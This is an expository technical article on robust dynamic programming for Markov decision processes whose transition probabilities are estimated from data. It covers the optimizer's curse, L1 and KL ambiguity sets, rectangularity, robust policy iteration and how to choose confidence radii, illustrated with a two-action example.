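# How pessimistic robust dynamic programming should be when transition probabilities are estimated

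## Planning with estimated transition probabilities

Robust dynamic programming is a family of methods for choosing actions over time when the probabilities in the planner's model may be wrong. The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers have used since the 1950s for problems such as managing stock and replacing machinery. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that move. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

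Ordinary dynamic programming takes the transition probabilities as given. In practice, an analyst or a learning agent has to estimate them from finite data, and nobody knows how far off the estimates are. A robust planner therefore plans for the worst model within some distance of its estimate. If the chosen distance is too small, the protection fails. If it is too large, the planner rejects good actions because they would do badly under models that the data have nearly ruled out.

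### Values and the Bellman operator

Rewards arrive over many periods, and the planner usually adds them up using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward $t$ periods away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward of 1 in every period is worth 50 in total. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a planner who starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The optimal value function $v^*$ gives the highest such sum from each state.

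To find $v^*$, dynamic programming uses the Bellman operator $T$, which turns one guess about the worth of each state into a better one:

$$Tv(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the highest expected value the planner can get by acting once and then collecting $v(s')$ in the next state $s'$. $v^*$ is the only guess that this update leaves unchanged.

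There is only one because the operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. For a fixed action, the two updated values differ by $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the differences $u(s') - v(s')$. The weights are probabilities, so this average is at most $d$ in absolute value. Each action's value therefore differs by at most $\gamma d$, and so does the largest of them. In symbols, $\|Tu - Tv\|_\infty \le \gamma \|u - v\|_\infty$, where the norm is the largest absolute difference in any state.

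The operator is also monotone, so a higher guess for one state never lowers the updated value of another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves both properties and uses them to show that a planner can act optimally from every starting state with a fixed rule, without randomizing or remembering the past. In each state, the planner takes an action that attains the maximum when $v = v^*$.

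### Three ways to compute the optimal policy

Value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly, starting from an arbitrary guess. After $t$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error, so at $\gamma = 0.98$ this bound takes 35 rounds to halve. The user can stop once $Tv$ and $v$ differ by no more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ in every state. Then $v$ is within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$, and the policy that picks the best action according to $v$ loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ compared with an optimal policy.

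Policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960, starts from any policy and computes its exact value by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. It then switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Each change improves the policy and there are finitely many policies, so the procedure reaches the optimum in a finite number of steps, as *Parallel and Flexible Dynamic Programming via the Randomized Mini-Batch Operator* (2021) explains. It tends to need many fewer rounds than value iteration, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), but with many states, solving the linear system takes a lot of computation in every round.

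Modified policy iteration (Puterman and Shin, 1978) keeps policy iteration's improvement step but replaces the exact solution with a few applications of the current policy's operator, which is the Bellman operator without the maximum. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) compares all three methods by how many times they apply this operator between improvements. Value iteration applies it once, modified policy iteration $n$ times, and policy iteration in effect infinitely many times. Robust planning can use the same algorithms but replace $T$ with a robust Bellman operator, which evaluates each action under the worst probabilities in a set.

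### Estimating the probabilities by counting

The standard estimate is a frequency. If the record holds $N(s,a)$ transitions out of state $s$ under action $a$, and $N(s,a,s')$ of them ended in $s'$, then

$$\hat P(s,a,s') = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

The visit count is $N(s,a)$, and the estimates together form the nominal model. The plug-in policy is the one that would be optimal if the nominal model were exactly true. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, call such choices "as-if" decisions, as economists do, and describe them as standard practice in economics.

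Each frequency is unbiased, so its errors average to zero over repeated samples. For a true probability $p$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as much data. For $p = 0.7$, the standard deviation is 0.145 after 10 visits, 0.046 after 100 and 0.0145 after 1,000.

The error in computed values shrinks at roughly this rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation of a small engine-replacement problem in which the planner learns the transitions from samples. The mean error in the optimal value fell from 0.50 with 25 samples per state and action to 0.036 with 5,000, close to the square-root rate. The plug-in policy was correct in every run, even at 25 samples, so an error in the value need not change the decision. The simulation also computed a standard theoretical bound on the value error. At 25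 samples the bound averaged 14.0, about 28 times the actual error, so a planner that used it to set its level of caution would have guarded against far more error than occurred.

In field data, estimation error can shrink more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, used the records of a mail-order firm deciding which customers should get a catalog. They split the records into segments and estimated the value of the firm's existing policy from each. The standard deviation across segments was 6.4% of the value with 0.66 million transitions per segment and 2.9% with 16 million. It fell by a factor of about 2.2, while the square-root rule would have predicted a factor of about five.

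For a policy fixed in advance, the errors mostly scatter in both directions. But unbiased probabilities can still give a biased value, because the value of a policy is $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r^\pi$, which is not linear in the probabilities. Here $P^\pi$ and $r^\pi$ are the policy's transition matrix and expected rewards. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) shows that this bias shrinks like $1/N$ while the scatter shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the scatter dominates with a decent amount of data. In the catalog records, the firm's policy had an average estimated value of 28.65 dollars across 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations each, with a standard deviation of 0.97. That average is 11 cents above the full-data figure of 28.54, a bias too small to matter to a manager.

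### Why the errors stop cancelling when the planner optimizes

The problem arises when the planner uses the same estimates to choose between options. It picks the option with the highest estimated value, which is more likely than the others to be overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

If ten actions are all worth 5, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 6.5. A planner who always takes the action with the highest estimate therefore expects about 6.5 on average but receives 5, even though each individual estimate is unbiased. The average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two such actions, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten, so it grows with the number of actions, but more and more slowly.

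Normal errors are not essential. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Let $i^*$ be the action with the highest estimate $\hat v$ and $i'$ the action with the highest true value $v$. The estimate for $i^*$ is at least as high as the one for $i'$, and its true value is no higher. Hence

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

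Because $i'$ does not depend on the data, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the planner's disappointment, must average at least zero.

The size of the optimizer's curse depends on the problem. Positive correlation between the estimates weakens it, because a shared error raises or lowers them all together and does little to favour one action over another. Clear differences between the true values also weaken it, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced a column of simulation results after a reader spotted an error. For three actions whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original paper. The planner picks the best action 73% of the time in that case, but its forecasts are still badly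 inflated.

In an MDP the planner takes a maximum in every state. For any fixed guess $v$, the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, so an update with estimated probabilities is on average either correct or too high. Because the update is monotone, an inflated value in one state carries back to the states that lead to it. Mannor and colleagues measured the resulting bias on the catalog data. They ran policy iteration on a random 1% of the records, about 1.6 million observations, and then re-estimated the resulting policy's value on the held-out records. The original estimate was too high by about 6.3% of the true optimal value of 33.59 dollars, or a little over two dollars. For a fixed policy, the same kind of data from the same firm produced a bias of eleven cents.

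Holding back data corrects the forecast, but the policy may still be the wrong one. With a fifth of the records used for planning, the forecast was 1.6% too high and the policy earned 0.9% less than the best policy computed from all the data. Mannor and colleagues had no remedy for the 0.9% loss and doubted that a general one exists, because the loss comes from information missing from the planning data.

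*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) shows that if the plug-in policy falls short of the optimum by more than $\epsilon$, then in some state the nominal model has either undervalued the optimal policy by at least $\epsilon/2$ or overvalued some other policy by at least $\epsilon/2$. Pessimism guards against overvaluation by marking down actions with little data, but this makes undervaluation more likely. A planner that marks down such actions enough will reject the best action if the data contain few trials of it.

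Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the action's value and rank the actions by the result. This removes the curse if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. An ambiguity set, the set of transition probabilities that a robust planner treats as possible, doesn't require a prior, but the planner must still choose its radius, which is how far it extends from the nominal model.

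### A two-action example

The smallest case that shows the problem is a single decision between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 6. The risky action gives a reward of 10 with some probability unknown to the planner, and 0 otherwise. The true probability is 0.7, so the risky action has an expected reward of 7 and is the better choice. In the planner's data, the risky action succeeded in seven of ten trials. The estimated probability in the nominal model is therefore also 0.7, which gives the risky action a plug-in value of 7, so the plug-in policy chooses it.

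That record matches the true probability exactly, but most records of ten trials would not. With a true probability of 0.7, there is a 15% chance of five successes or fewer, in which case the plug-in planner would choose the safe action and earn 1 less than it could have. There is a 38% chance of eight or more, in which case it would make the right choice and forecast 8, 9 or 10. Averaged over all possible records, with ties going to the safe action, the plug-in planner forecasts 7.21 and earns 6.65.

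The planner's record could also have come from a worse action. A risky action that succeeds only half the time is worth 5, less than the safe one, but it yields seven or more successes in ten trials 17% of the time. The plug-in policy would choose the risky action in all of those cases.

The risky action is better than the safe one if its success probability exceeds 0.6, which is 0.1 below the estimate. A planner whose ambiguity set includes probabilities below 0.6 values the risky action at less than 6 and chooses the safe one. After ten trials, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.145, so a margin of one standard deviation reverses the decision, which is a mistake here. After 1,000 trials with the same success rate, the planner could use a margin of six standard deviations and still choose the risky action.

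Choosing the radius raises three questions. The first is how large it should be for a given visit count. The second is how much out-of-sample value (the value the policy earns under the true probabilities) the planner gives up when the nominal model was nearly right. The third is whether the policy and its computed value converge to the true optimum if the radius shrinks as data accumulate, or whether a cautious planner can stop trying the risky action after ten trials and never reach 1,000.

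## The worst-case Bellman operator and robust policy iteration

In the two-action example, caution means subtracting a margin from one estimated probability. An MDP has a whole distribution over next states for every state and action, so the planner needs a rule for how far each distribution may lie from its estimate. The usual rule draws a ball around each one:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \{\,p : D(p, \hat P(s,a)) \le \text{radius}\,\}.$$

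Here $p$ is a probability distribution over next states and $D$ is a measure of distance. The ambiguity set contains every transition model whose distributions each lie in their own ball. At radius zero it contains only the nominal model, so the robust policy is the plug-in policy.

Researchers have studied such problems since the 1970s. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, credit two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, with the first efficient ways to compute the robust Bellman operator:

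$$T_{\text{rob}}\,v(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

For each action, the inner minimum is the lowest expected value under any distribution in the ball. The planner then takes the action with the highest minimum.

### Why the update still converges

Taking the minimum over distributions leaves the contraction factor at $\gamma$. Suppose two guesses $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. For a fixed action and a fixed distribution $p$, the updated values differ by at most $\gamma d$, as in ordinary dynamic programming. Let $p$ be the worst distribution for $v$. The minimum for $u$ is no higher than the value of $u$ at this $p$, which is at most $\gamma d$ above the minimum for $v$. Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the opposite bound, and taking the best action preserves both. The robust operator therefore has exactly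 one fixed point, and value iteration converges to it at the same rate as in the ordinary case, with the same stopping rule.

This argument does not use rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Grand-Clément proves the contraction for any compact ambiguity set. Rectangularity matters for whether the fixed point equals the robust value, which is the best worst-case value the planner can guarantee. The operator chooses a worst distribution separately for each state and action. If the ambiguity set allows every combination of these choices, they form a model in the set, and the fixed point is the robust value. Otherwise, the operator may combine parts of several models into one that the set excludes. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that the fixed point then need not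 equal the robust value.

### The radius as a penalty

For two common distances, we can calculate directly how much the inner minimum lowers the expected value. Let $w(s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')$ be the value of landing in state $s'$.

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Moving an amount $x$ of probability from one successor to another changes two entries by $x$ each and uses up $2x$ of distance, so a ball of radius $\psi$ allows moves of up to $\psi/2$ in total. The most damaging move takes probability from the best successor and gives it to the worst. Hence

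$$\min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,w(s') = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,a,s')\,w(s') - \frac{\psi}{2}\Bigl(\max_{s'} w(s') - \min_{s'} w(s')\Bigr),$$

as long as the best successor has at least $\psi/2$ of probability to lose. Once it runs out, the next best successor supplies the rest, and the cost grows more slowly. Suppose three successors are worth 20, 10 and 0 and have nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. At $\psi = 0.4$ the worst case moves 0.1 from the first successor and 0.1 from the second, at a total cost of 3, while the formula would give 4. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, use this greedy procedure. After sorting the successors by value, it takes time proportional to their number.

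In the two-action example, the spread is 10, so the robust value of the risky action is $7 - 5\psi$. The planner switches to the safe action when $\psi$ exceeds 0.2.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_{s'} p(s') \log\bigl(p(s')/\hat P(s,a,s')\bigr)$, leads to a different penalty. Let each probability change by a small fraction $h(s')$, so that $p = \hat P(1+h)$, where $h$ averages zero under the nominal model. The divergence is then approximately half the nominal average of $h^2$. For a given average of $h^2$, the expected worth falls most when $h$ is proportional to the negative of $w$ minus its mean. Scaling $h$ to use up a radius of $\rho$ gives

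$$\min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,w(s') \approx \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,a,s')\,w(s') - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

The risky action has a nominal variance of 21. According to this formula, the planner stops choosing it when $\rho$ exceeds 0.0238, but the exact threshold is 0.0226.

The two penalties differ greatly for rare events. Suppose an action yields a reward of 10 except for a nominal 0.1% chance of yielding nothing. An L1 radius of 0.2 still lowers its value by 1, because the spread is 10, while a KL radius of 0.0226 lowers it by only about 0.12. The square-root formula gives 0.07, too low by almost half, because a radius that is small for a probability of 0.3 is too large for the approximation at 0.001. A KL ball also never gives any probability to a successor that the nominal model rules out, since the divergence would be infinite. An L1 ball does so whenever the planner lists that successor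 as possible. If the nominal model uses raw frequencies, a KL planner therefore ignores any disaster absent from its data.

In both cases, the robust update is the ordinary update minus a penalty that grows with the radius. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) puts rewards in the ambiguity set along with the transitions. The penalty for uncertain rewards is even simpler. If each reward could be up to $\alpha$ below its estimate, the update subtracts $\alpha$.

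Small penalties add up over a long horizon. A penalty of 0.1 in every period lowers the value by $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 at $\gamma = 0.98$. A long horizon also makes each penalty larger, because the spread of $w$ includes the values of later states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the same discount factor, those values can range from 0 to 50. An L1 radius of 0.02 can then lower the value by as much as 0.5 in one update, which is half of the largest possible reward.

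Some algorithms use the penalty directly and skip the inner minimization. Ho and colleagues describe one such method, by Derman and colleagues (2021), which solves robust problems almost as fast as ordinary ones. However, its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative or not add up to 1. The planner then guards against models that cannot exist, and the policy can be too cautious.

### Robust policy iteration step by step

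Robust policy iteration alternates between evaluation and improvement, like the ordinary version, but the evaluation step now includes a search for the worst model:

1. Start with any policy $\pi$.
2. Find the model in the ambiguity set that is worst for $\pi$, and compute the value $v$ of $\pi$ under that model.
3. In each state, compute the worst-case value of every action when the next state is worth $v(s')$, and switch to the best action.
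4. If the policy has changed, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 is itself an MDP. Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an opponent called nature, and once the policy is fixed, nature is the only player left. Its actions in each state are the distributions in the ball, and its reward is the planner's loss. An inner policy iteration can solve this MDP. It starts with a guessed model, computes the policy's value under that model by solving the linear equations, replaces each distribution with the worst one in the ball for that value, and repeats until the model stops changing.

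Each round of the outer loop produces a policy at least as good as the last. The value $v$ of the current policy is the fixed point of that policy's worst-case update. The new policy takes the best action in each state, so its update maps $v$ to a value at least as high. Because this update is monotone, applying it repeatedly never lowers the value, and the values converge to the new policy's worst-case value. As in ordinary policy iteration, there are only finitely many policies, so with a consistent tie-breaking rule the algorithm stops at the robust optimum.

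The robust optimum may differ from the true optimum. In the two-action example with an L1 radius of 0.3, suppose the algorithm starts with the risky action. Its worst-case value is 5.5, so the first improvement step switches to the safe action, which has a value of 6. The next round changes nothing, and the algorithm stops. The risky action's true value is 7, but further rounds would not change the choice because they repeat the same calculation on the same ambiguity set. With a radius below 0.2, the algorithm would have chosen the risky action. Some variants shrink the radius between rounds as visits accumulate, and they need a separate proof of convergence.

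In January 2026, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the first proof that robust policy iteration is fast in the worst case, in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*. Their proof covers sets that limit the largest error in any single probability. For a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. In May, Asadi and colleagues extended the result to L1 sets and bounded the number of outer rounds for any compact set.

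The bound on outer rounds comes from eliminating actions one by one. Suppose a policy's action falls furthest short of the best robust action in state $s$, by an amount $g$, when both are measured with the optimal robust values. The policy's value error is then at least $g$ in $s$ and at most $g/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. Any later policy that uses the same action in $s$ must have an error at least $1-\gamma$ times the original. But each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so after enough rounds no later policy can use that action in $s$. At $\gamma = 0.98$ this takes at most 194 rounds for each state and action.

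In practice the algorithm needs far fewer rounds. Asadi and colleagues ran it in exact arithmetic on five test problems with up to 256 states, including inventory management and machine replacement. On the four standard problems, the number of outer rounds stayed in the low double digits. On the fifth, a long chain of states designed to make the algorithm slow, it grew in proportion to the number of states. These figures are for a discount factor of 0.5, which makes the planner very short-sighted, but the trends were similar at the other discount factors they tried.

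The evaluation step takes most of the computation. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reduces this by evaluating each policy only approximately, as modified policy iteration does, and still converges at the same linear rate. For each state, it also uses a specialized algorithm instead of a standard linear-programming solver. Ho and colleagues have since developed methods for several other distances, including KL divergence. These methods run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary dynamic programming. With such methods available, computing time is rarely a good reason to choose a particular radius.

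### What rectangularity costs

Rectangularity allows the worst case to occur in every state simultaneously, which can be far too pessimistic when the estimation errors in different states are linked. Suppose a planner passes through two states. The first pays 10 with probability $q$ and the second pays 10 with probability $1-q$, and the data place $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Ignoring discounting, the two states have a combined expected payoff of 10 for any $q$. A rectangular set allows $q = 0.4$ in the first state and $q = 0.6$ in the second, so the worst-case value is 8.

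Such links are common because a few physical or economic quantities often determine all the transition probabilities. Li and colleagues describe an inventory problem in which a single rate of customer demand determines the transition probabilities from every stock level. A rectangular set built from several possible rates also includes models in which demand is high whenever the shelves are nearly empty and low whenever they are full.

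Even independent errors rarely all go in the same direction. Suppose a rectangular set allows each of 100 independent estimates to be off by two standard deviations. Its worst corner is a Euclidean distance of 20 standard deviations from the centre, while the actual errors typically put the truth about 10 away. An ellipsoid excludes such corners. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, note that with plenty of data, ellipsoids around the maximum likelihood estimate are the smallest possible confidence sets, and are generally not rectangular. Running value iteration on such a set in effect solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set that contains it. The resulting policy is too cautious and may do poorly out of sample.

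A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, removes some of this pessimism by letting nature choose separately for each state while keeping the links between actions in the same state. Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability $q$ and another does so with probability $1-q$, where $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1. A planner who tosses a fair coin between them reaches the good state half the time, whatever $q$ is. S-rectangularity preserves this result, but full rectangularity lets nature set both probabilities to zero, so the planner's worst-case chance of reaching the good state is zero. Dynamic programming still works for convex s-rectangular sets, but the best policy may have to randomize, as it does here. Ho and colleagues report that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies when the ambiguity set comes from data.

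Dropping rectangularity altogether makes the problem intractable in general. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard when the ambiguity set is a general polyhedron.

Grand-Clément explains the difficulty with the classic puzzle of deciding whether a map of towns and one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town is a state, with a reward of 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. The ambiguity set contains every model that follows the roads and in which the probabilities of entering each town from all possible towns sum to 1. Under the worst model, the traveller stays away from home for as long as possible. The condition on entering each town caps the average time between visits home at the number of towns, $n$. The worst-case value falls to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when a full round trip exists, so computing it solves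 the puzzle. A rectangular set could not express the condition on entering each town, because that condition links the transition probabilities out of different towns.

Grand-Clément also proves that, conversely, a convex, compact set must be s-rectangular if the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for it whatever the rewards, discount factor and starting state. A planner who wants to keep the links between states therefore has to give up exact dynamic programming. Li, Kuhn and Sutter offer gradient-based methods for this case, including one that reaches accuracy $\epsilon$ in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many iterations.

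Robust dynamic programming can also ignore what the planner could learn from experience. In the coin-toss example, suppose $q$ is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The planner then learns $q$ from a single observation and can reach the good state on every later visit. The policy from the robust Bellman equation still tosses the coin every time, because solving the equation only finds the best policy among those that ignore the past.

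### Estimation error, a changed environment and aversion to risk

A planner might want a margin of safety for three reasons, and more data removes only one of them. That reason is estimation error, which comes from having a finite record and shrinks as the record grows.

More data does not shrink a change in the environment after training. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to work in the physical world. A million simulated runs can give almost perfect estimates of the simulator's transition probabilities without narrowing the gap between the simulator and the real world. The planner has to set the radius for such a change by judging what could change.

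Risk aversion concerns outcomes whose probabilities the planner knows. Someone who values money by its square root prefers a sure 6 to a 70% chance of 10, since $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ exceeds $0.7\sqrt{10} \approx 2.21$. More data about the risky action would not change this preference. Ho and colleagues describe the planner in a robust MDP as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", meaning that it cares only about expected reward but doubts the probabilities used to compute it.

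Robust planning and risk aversion are easy to confuse because they lead to the same formula. In a KL ball, the exact worst case multiplies each nominal probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-w(s')/\beta}$, where $\beta$ depends on the radius. Apart from a term for the radius, the resulting value is $-\beta \log \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,a,s')\,e^{-w(s')/\beta}$. This is also what a gamble is worth to someone with exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion. But a risk-averse planner's $\beta$ is a fixed preference, whereas a robust planner's $\beta$ grows without limit as the radius shrinks, so the robust value approaches the plain expectation.

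An agent that learns from a limited record and then acts in a changed environment needs two separate allowances. Blanchet and colleagues call this "double pessimism". For each policy, the planner takes two minima:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}}\; \min_{\tilde P \in \Phi(P)} v^{\pi,\tilde P}.$$

The outer set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the training environments that are consistent with the data. For each environment $P$ in $\mathcal{C}$, the inner set $\Phi(P)$ contains the environments the agent might meet later if $P$ were the true training environment. As data accumulate, $\mathcal{C}$ shrinks towards a single model, while $\Phi(P)$ stays the same size.

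Suppose the planner in the two-action example subtracts one standard deviation from the estimated success probability to allow for estimation error, and a further 0.05 in case the risky action becomes less reliable after training. After ten trials with seven successes, the worst-case probability is $0.7 - 0.145 - 0.05 = 0.505$, and the planner chooses the safe action. If the success rate stays at 0.7, it switches to the risky action after about 84 trials. Without the extra 0.05, it would switch after about 21. As the number of trials grows, the worst-case probability approaches 0.65, so the planner's value for the risky action approaches 6.5 rather than 7.

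A single combined margin would fail in one of two ways. If the planner kept the initial margin of 0.195 fixed and the success rate stayed at 0.7, it would keep rejecting the risky action no matter how many trials it observed. If it shrank the whole margin as data came in, it would eventually have no protection against a change in the environment.

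## Choosing a radius that contains the true model

The usual way to guard against estimation error is to require coverage, meaning that the ambiguity set contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least $1-\delta$. The planner picks the failure rate $\delta$, often 0.05. The coverage probability is over random draws of the data, so if many planners each collected their own data from the same MDP and built a set by the same rule, at most about a fraction $\delta$ of the sets would exclude the true probabilities.

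### Why coverage makes the forecast safe

If the true model is in the ambiguity set, a policy's robust value (its worst case over the set) cannot exceed what the policy earns under the true model. The robust policy therefore earns at least its robust value with probability at least equal to the set's coverage, a result that Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. The argument works for any ambiguity set, rectangular or not.

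The guarantee also holds for every policy at once, because whenever the set contains the true model, each policy's robust value is a safe estimate of its return. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) proves this for the rectangular sets discussed below. This matters because the planner uses the data to choose its policy. A guarantee for one policy fixed in advance would not carry over to the chosen policy, for the same reason that the highest of several unbiased estimates is biased upward (the optimizer's curse).

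The plug-in policy has no such protection. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, constructs a small MDP in which more data does not help. The plug-in forecast is safe with probability exactly 0.5 at every odd sample size, and the probability is highest with two samples, at 0.75.

Coverage alone does not guarantee a good policy. A set containing every possible model has perfect coverage but gives useless forecasts. The planner therefore chooses the smallest radius for which it can prove coverage.

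### Deriving the L1 radius

Take one state and action with $n$ recorded visits. Let $p$ be the true distribution over the $S$ possible next states and $\hat p$ the observed frequencies. Weissman and colleagues bounded the L1 distance between $p$ and $\hat p$ in 2003, and Petrik and Russell give an elementary proof of it.

They first rewrite the distance in terms of sets of next states. The states whose frequency is too high have an excess that exactly matches the shortfall of the others, so

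$$\|\hat p - p\|_1 = 2 \max_{Q}\,\bigl[\hat p(Q) - p(Q)\bigr],$$

where $Q$ ranges over subsets of the states. For a fixed subset, $\hat p(Q)$ is just the share of $n$ trials in which an event happened. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its mean, limits the probability that this share is too high by $\psi/2$ or more to $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$.

Nobody knows in advance which subset will have the largest error, so the proof allows for all of them. The union bound says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Leaving out the empty set and the full set, whose errors are always zero, there are $2^S-2$ subsets, and

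$$\Pr\bigl(\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge \psi\bigr) \le (2^S-2)\,e^{-n\psi^2/2}.$$

A second union bound covers the whole MDP. With $A$ actions in each state there are $SA$ distributions to estimate, and the planner gives each a failure rate of $\delta/(SA)$, so that the total is at most $\delta$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta/(SA)$, solving for $\psi$ and rounding $2^S-2$ up to $2^S$ gives

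$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{S A\, 2^S}{\delta}}.$$

*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) describes this as the usual choice when data are limited. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) has the same derivation without the rounding.

The formula depends only on the visit count and the size of the problem. It holds for any true probabilities and any number of visits. To be this general, Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the most variable case, an event with a probability of one half, even when the recorded transitions appear much less variable.

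The failure rate $\delta$ has little influence on the radius, because it appears inside a logarithm. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds only 2.3 to the logarithm.

### The chi-squared radius

Statisticians have another way to build a confidence set, which is to keep every distribution that a hypothesis test would not reject. Blesch and Eisenhauer do this with the KL divergence. If $N$ is the visit count and $\omega$ the confidence level, their radius is

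$$\rho = \frac{F^{-1}(\omega)}{2N},$$

where $F$ is the distribution function of a chi-squared variable. Its degrees of freedom are the number of observed next states minus one. They take the calibration from Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and from *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, which shows how divergence-based sets arise as confidence sets for probability vectors.

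With two outcomes the rule reduces to something familiar. For a success probability $q$ close to the observed frequency $\hat q$, twice the visit count times the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{N(q-\hat q)^2}{\hat q(1-\hat q)},$$

which is the squared error measured in standard deviations. The 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom is 3.84, or 1.96 squared. The set is therefore close to the textbook interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Unlike the L1 set, it narrows when the observed frequencies show little variability.

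This coverage is approximate and becomes exact only as $N$ goes to infinity. Ramani likewise lists KL divergence among the distances that meet the coverage condition only approximately. In a small sample, the size of the error depends on the true probabilities. With a true success rate of 0.7 and ten trials, a nominal 95% set contains the truth 96% of the time. With a true rate of 0.95, all ten trials succeed 60% of the time. The set then contains only the model in which the action always succeeds, which is not the true model, so coverage is at most 40%.

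### The two radii in the two-action example

In the two-action example, success and failure are the two states, so the L1 formula has $S=2$ and $A=2$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\log 320 \approx 5.77$. After ten trials with seven successes, the radius is about 1.07, and the worst case moves 0.54 of probability from success to failure. The risky action then has a worst-case value of about 1.6, so the planner takes the safe action.

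If the observed frequency stays at 0.7, the radius falls below the switching point of 0.2 at $n = 289$.

With the chi-squared rule at 95%, the planner changes its choice much earlier, at 81 trials using the square-root formula for the KL penalty and at 86 using the exact divergence. However, this radius gives 95% confidence for one distribution, while the L1 radius gives it for all four state-action pairs jointly. If the chi-squared rule uses the same failure rate per distribution as the L1 radius, $0.05/4$, the planner switches at 139 trials with the exact divergence.

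| Rule | Risky action's worst-case value after 10 trials | Trials needed to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 radius with $2^S$ | 1.6 | 289 |
| L1 radius with $2^S-2$ | 2.0 | 254 |
| KL radius, failure rate $0.05/4$ | 3.2 | 139 |
| KL radius, failure rate 0.05 | 4.0 | 86 |

Rounding up to $2^S$ accounts for 35 of the 289 trials. Another 115 come from using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every sample size, instead of a large-sample approximation. The rest of the gap comes from the union bound, which requires more trials than necessary here because the safe action's reward is known and the planner has only one distribution to estimate.

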